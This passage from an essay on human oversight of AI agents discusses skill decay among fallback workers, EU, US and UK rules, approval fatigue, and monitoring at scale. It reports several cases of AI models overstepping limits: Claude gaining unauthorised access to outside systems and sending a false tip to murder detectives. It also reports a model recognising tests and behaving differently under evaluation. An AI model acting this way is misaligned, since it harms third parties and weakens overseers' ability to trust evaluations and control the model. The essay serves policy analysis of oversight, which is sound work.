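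This firm counts a failure only as lost revenue, and by that measure it is making no mistake. If each task that went wrong during a failure cost the firm and everyone else combined more than about 3.1 times the lost revenue, society would gain from keeping the worker involved. The firm would still refuse to do so unless it had to pay for the harm to others.

Worker mobility changes which workers get practice. An employer with no rivals involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain and it can build a usable fallback cheaply. In the two-firm version, both firms pay the same market wages, and workers choose between them partly by how much skill they will gain. A worker can take that skill to the other firm, which paid nothing for it. If workers care little about what they will learn, both firms invest less than a single employer would.

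If workers care a great deal about their future pay, firms can recruit them by involving them in the work. The firms then favour workers whose skill is just below the AI's, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. Competition for staff could therefore maintain the skills of the strongest workers but not those of the others. It could also lead one firm to train people and another to hire them away.

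The model has two periods and no data on real firms. It also assumes that an AI failure is obvious, so the worker simply steps in. With the Philadelphia tip, nobody knew anything had gone wrong. The model explains why a firm might lack a competent fallback, but not why it might fail to notice that it needs one.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

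These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The duties would usually not apply to an agent that edits an ordinary company's software.

The two articles address the ability to stop a system and the knowledge needed to judge it. The word "authority" partly protects an employee who uses the override. The articles do less to maintain skill, because they require training but set no minimum amount of practice without the system.

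Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then have to pay for some of the harm their models cause to others.

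Britain has proposed principles rather than duties. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The government wants its 2027 G20 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should come after international principles.

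### Could a rule keep the operator?

A rule can keep a person at the controls even when an employer would rather not pay for one, as the dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals does. It is much harder for a rule to make that person useful. If a law required human approval of every command, the cheapest way for a firm to comply would be to pay someone to approve commands quickly. If that person did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would miss about 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

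The Knight essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate could limit an agent to level 4, but the user could still approve everything it asks to do.

Regulators might do better to require results. They could have firms repeat the test in Anthropic's study, which showed approvers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and counted how many refused it. If only 5 percent refused, the firm would have to give its staff fewer decisions or better information, or leave the routine checks to a program. Regulators could also require practice. Singh and colleagues list measures some institutions already use, such as periods of work without AI, or having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's.

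A hospital that pays for its doctors to practice without automation may lose them to one that doesn't. An industry-wide rule would make every hospital pay, so none could save money by relying on the others. But the rule would also raise costs for all of them, so it is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs those costs. A law requiring operators on local telephone calls would not have been justified, because a caller who reached a wrong number lost only a few seconds. The case for a rule is strongest where failures hurt people outside the firm and tests show that operators prevent some of those failures.

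### Where the comparison fails

The older machines could do only a few things. The program at the Yokkaichi chemical plant moves two valves, so engineers could write fixed limits for both. An agent with a web browser can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard, and engineers are unlikely to foresee every action they should forbid, such as writing to murder detectives. Auto mode deals with this by having another AI judge each action in context, which means trusting that AI's judgement instead of fixed limits like those at Yokkaichi.

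Agents also produce far more activity than people can inspect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An automatic scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed an incident from January because it had overlooked a group of relevant records. Copies of one model can also share a fault, unlike a thousand clerks, who would make different mistakes.

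A lathe cuts the same way whether or not the foreman is looking, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, often remarked during tests for extreme misconduct that it was being tested. In a passage Willison quotes from its safety report on the model, Anthropic declined to give the full results because it did not trust them to represent real situations. The closest industrial precedent is the workers rather than the machines, since GE's operators at Lynn also changed how they worked when time-study men arrived.

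A model can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Some differences make agents easier to supervise than industrial machines. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, whereas numerically controlled lathes did not ask operators how to handle an unusually hard bar of metal. Programmers can also undo much of what an agent does. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the actions in its API sample to be irreversible, though that is about 8,000 of nearly a million actions.

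The largest difference from the industrial cases may come if agents exceed their supervisors across most kinds of work, because a firm may then have nobody who can work out afterwards whether an agent was right. Refinery computers weighed more factors than an operator could, but process engineers understood the plant well enough to check the computer's decisions afterwards. The Knight essay accepts that people supervising such agents could make the results worse by intervening. In Anthropic's trial, a program was already much better than people at one small part of supervision. When such programs check the agents, people test the programs, and those people will need enough skill to recognise a dangerous command that a program has let through.
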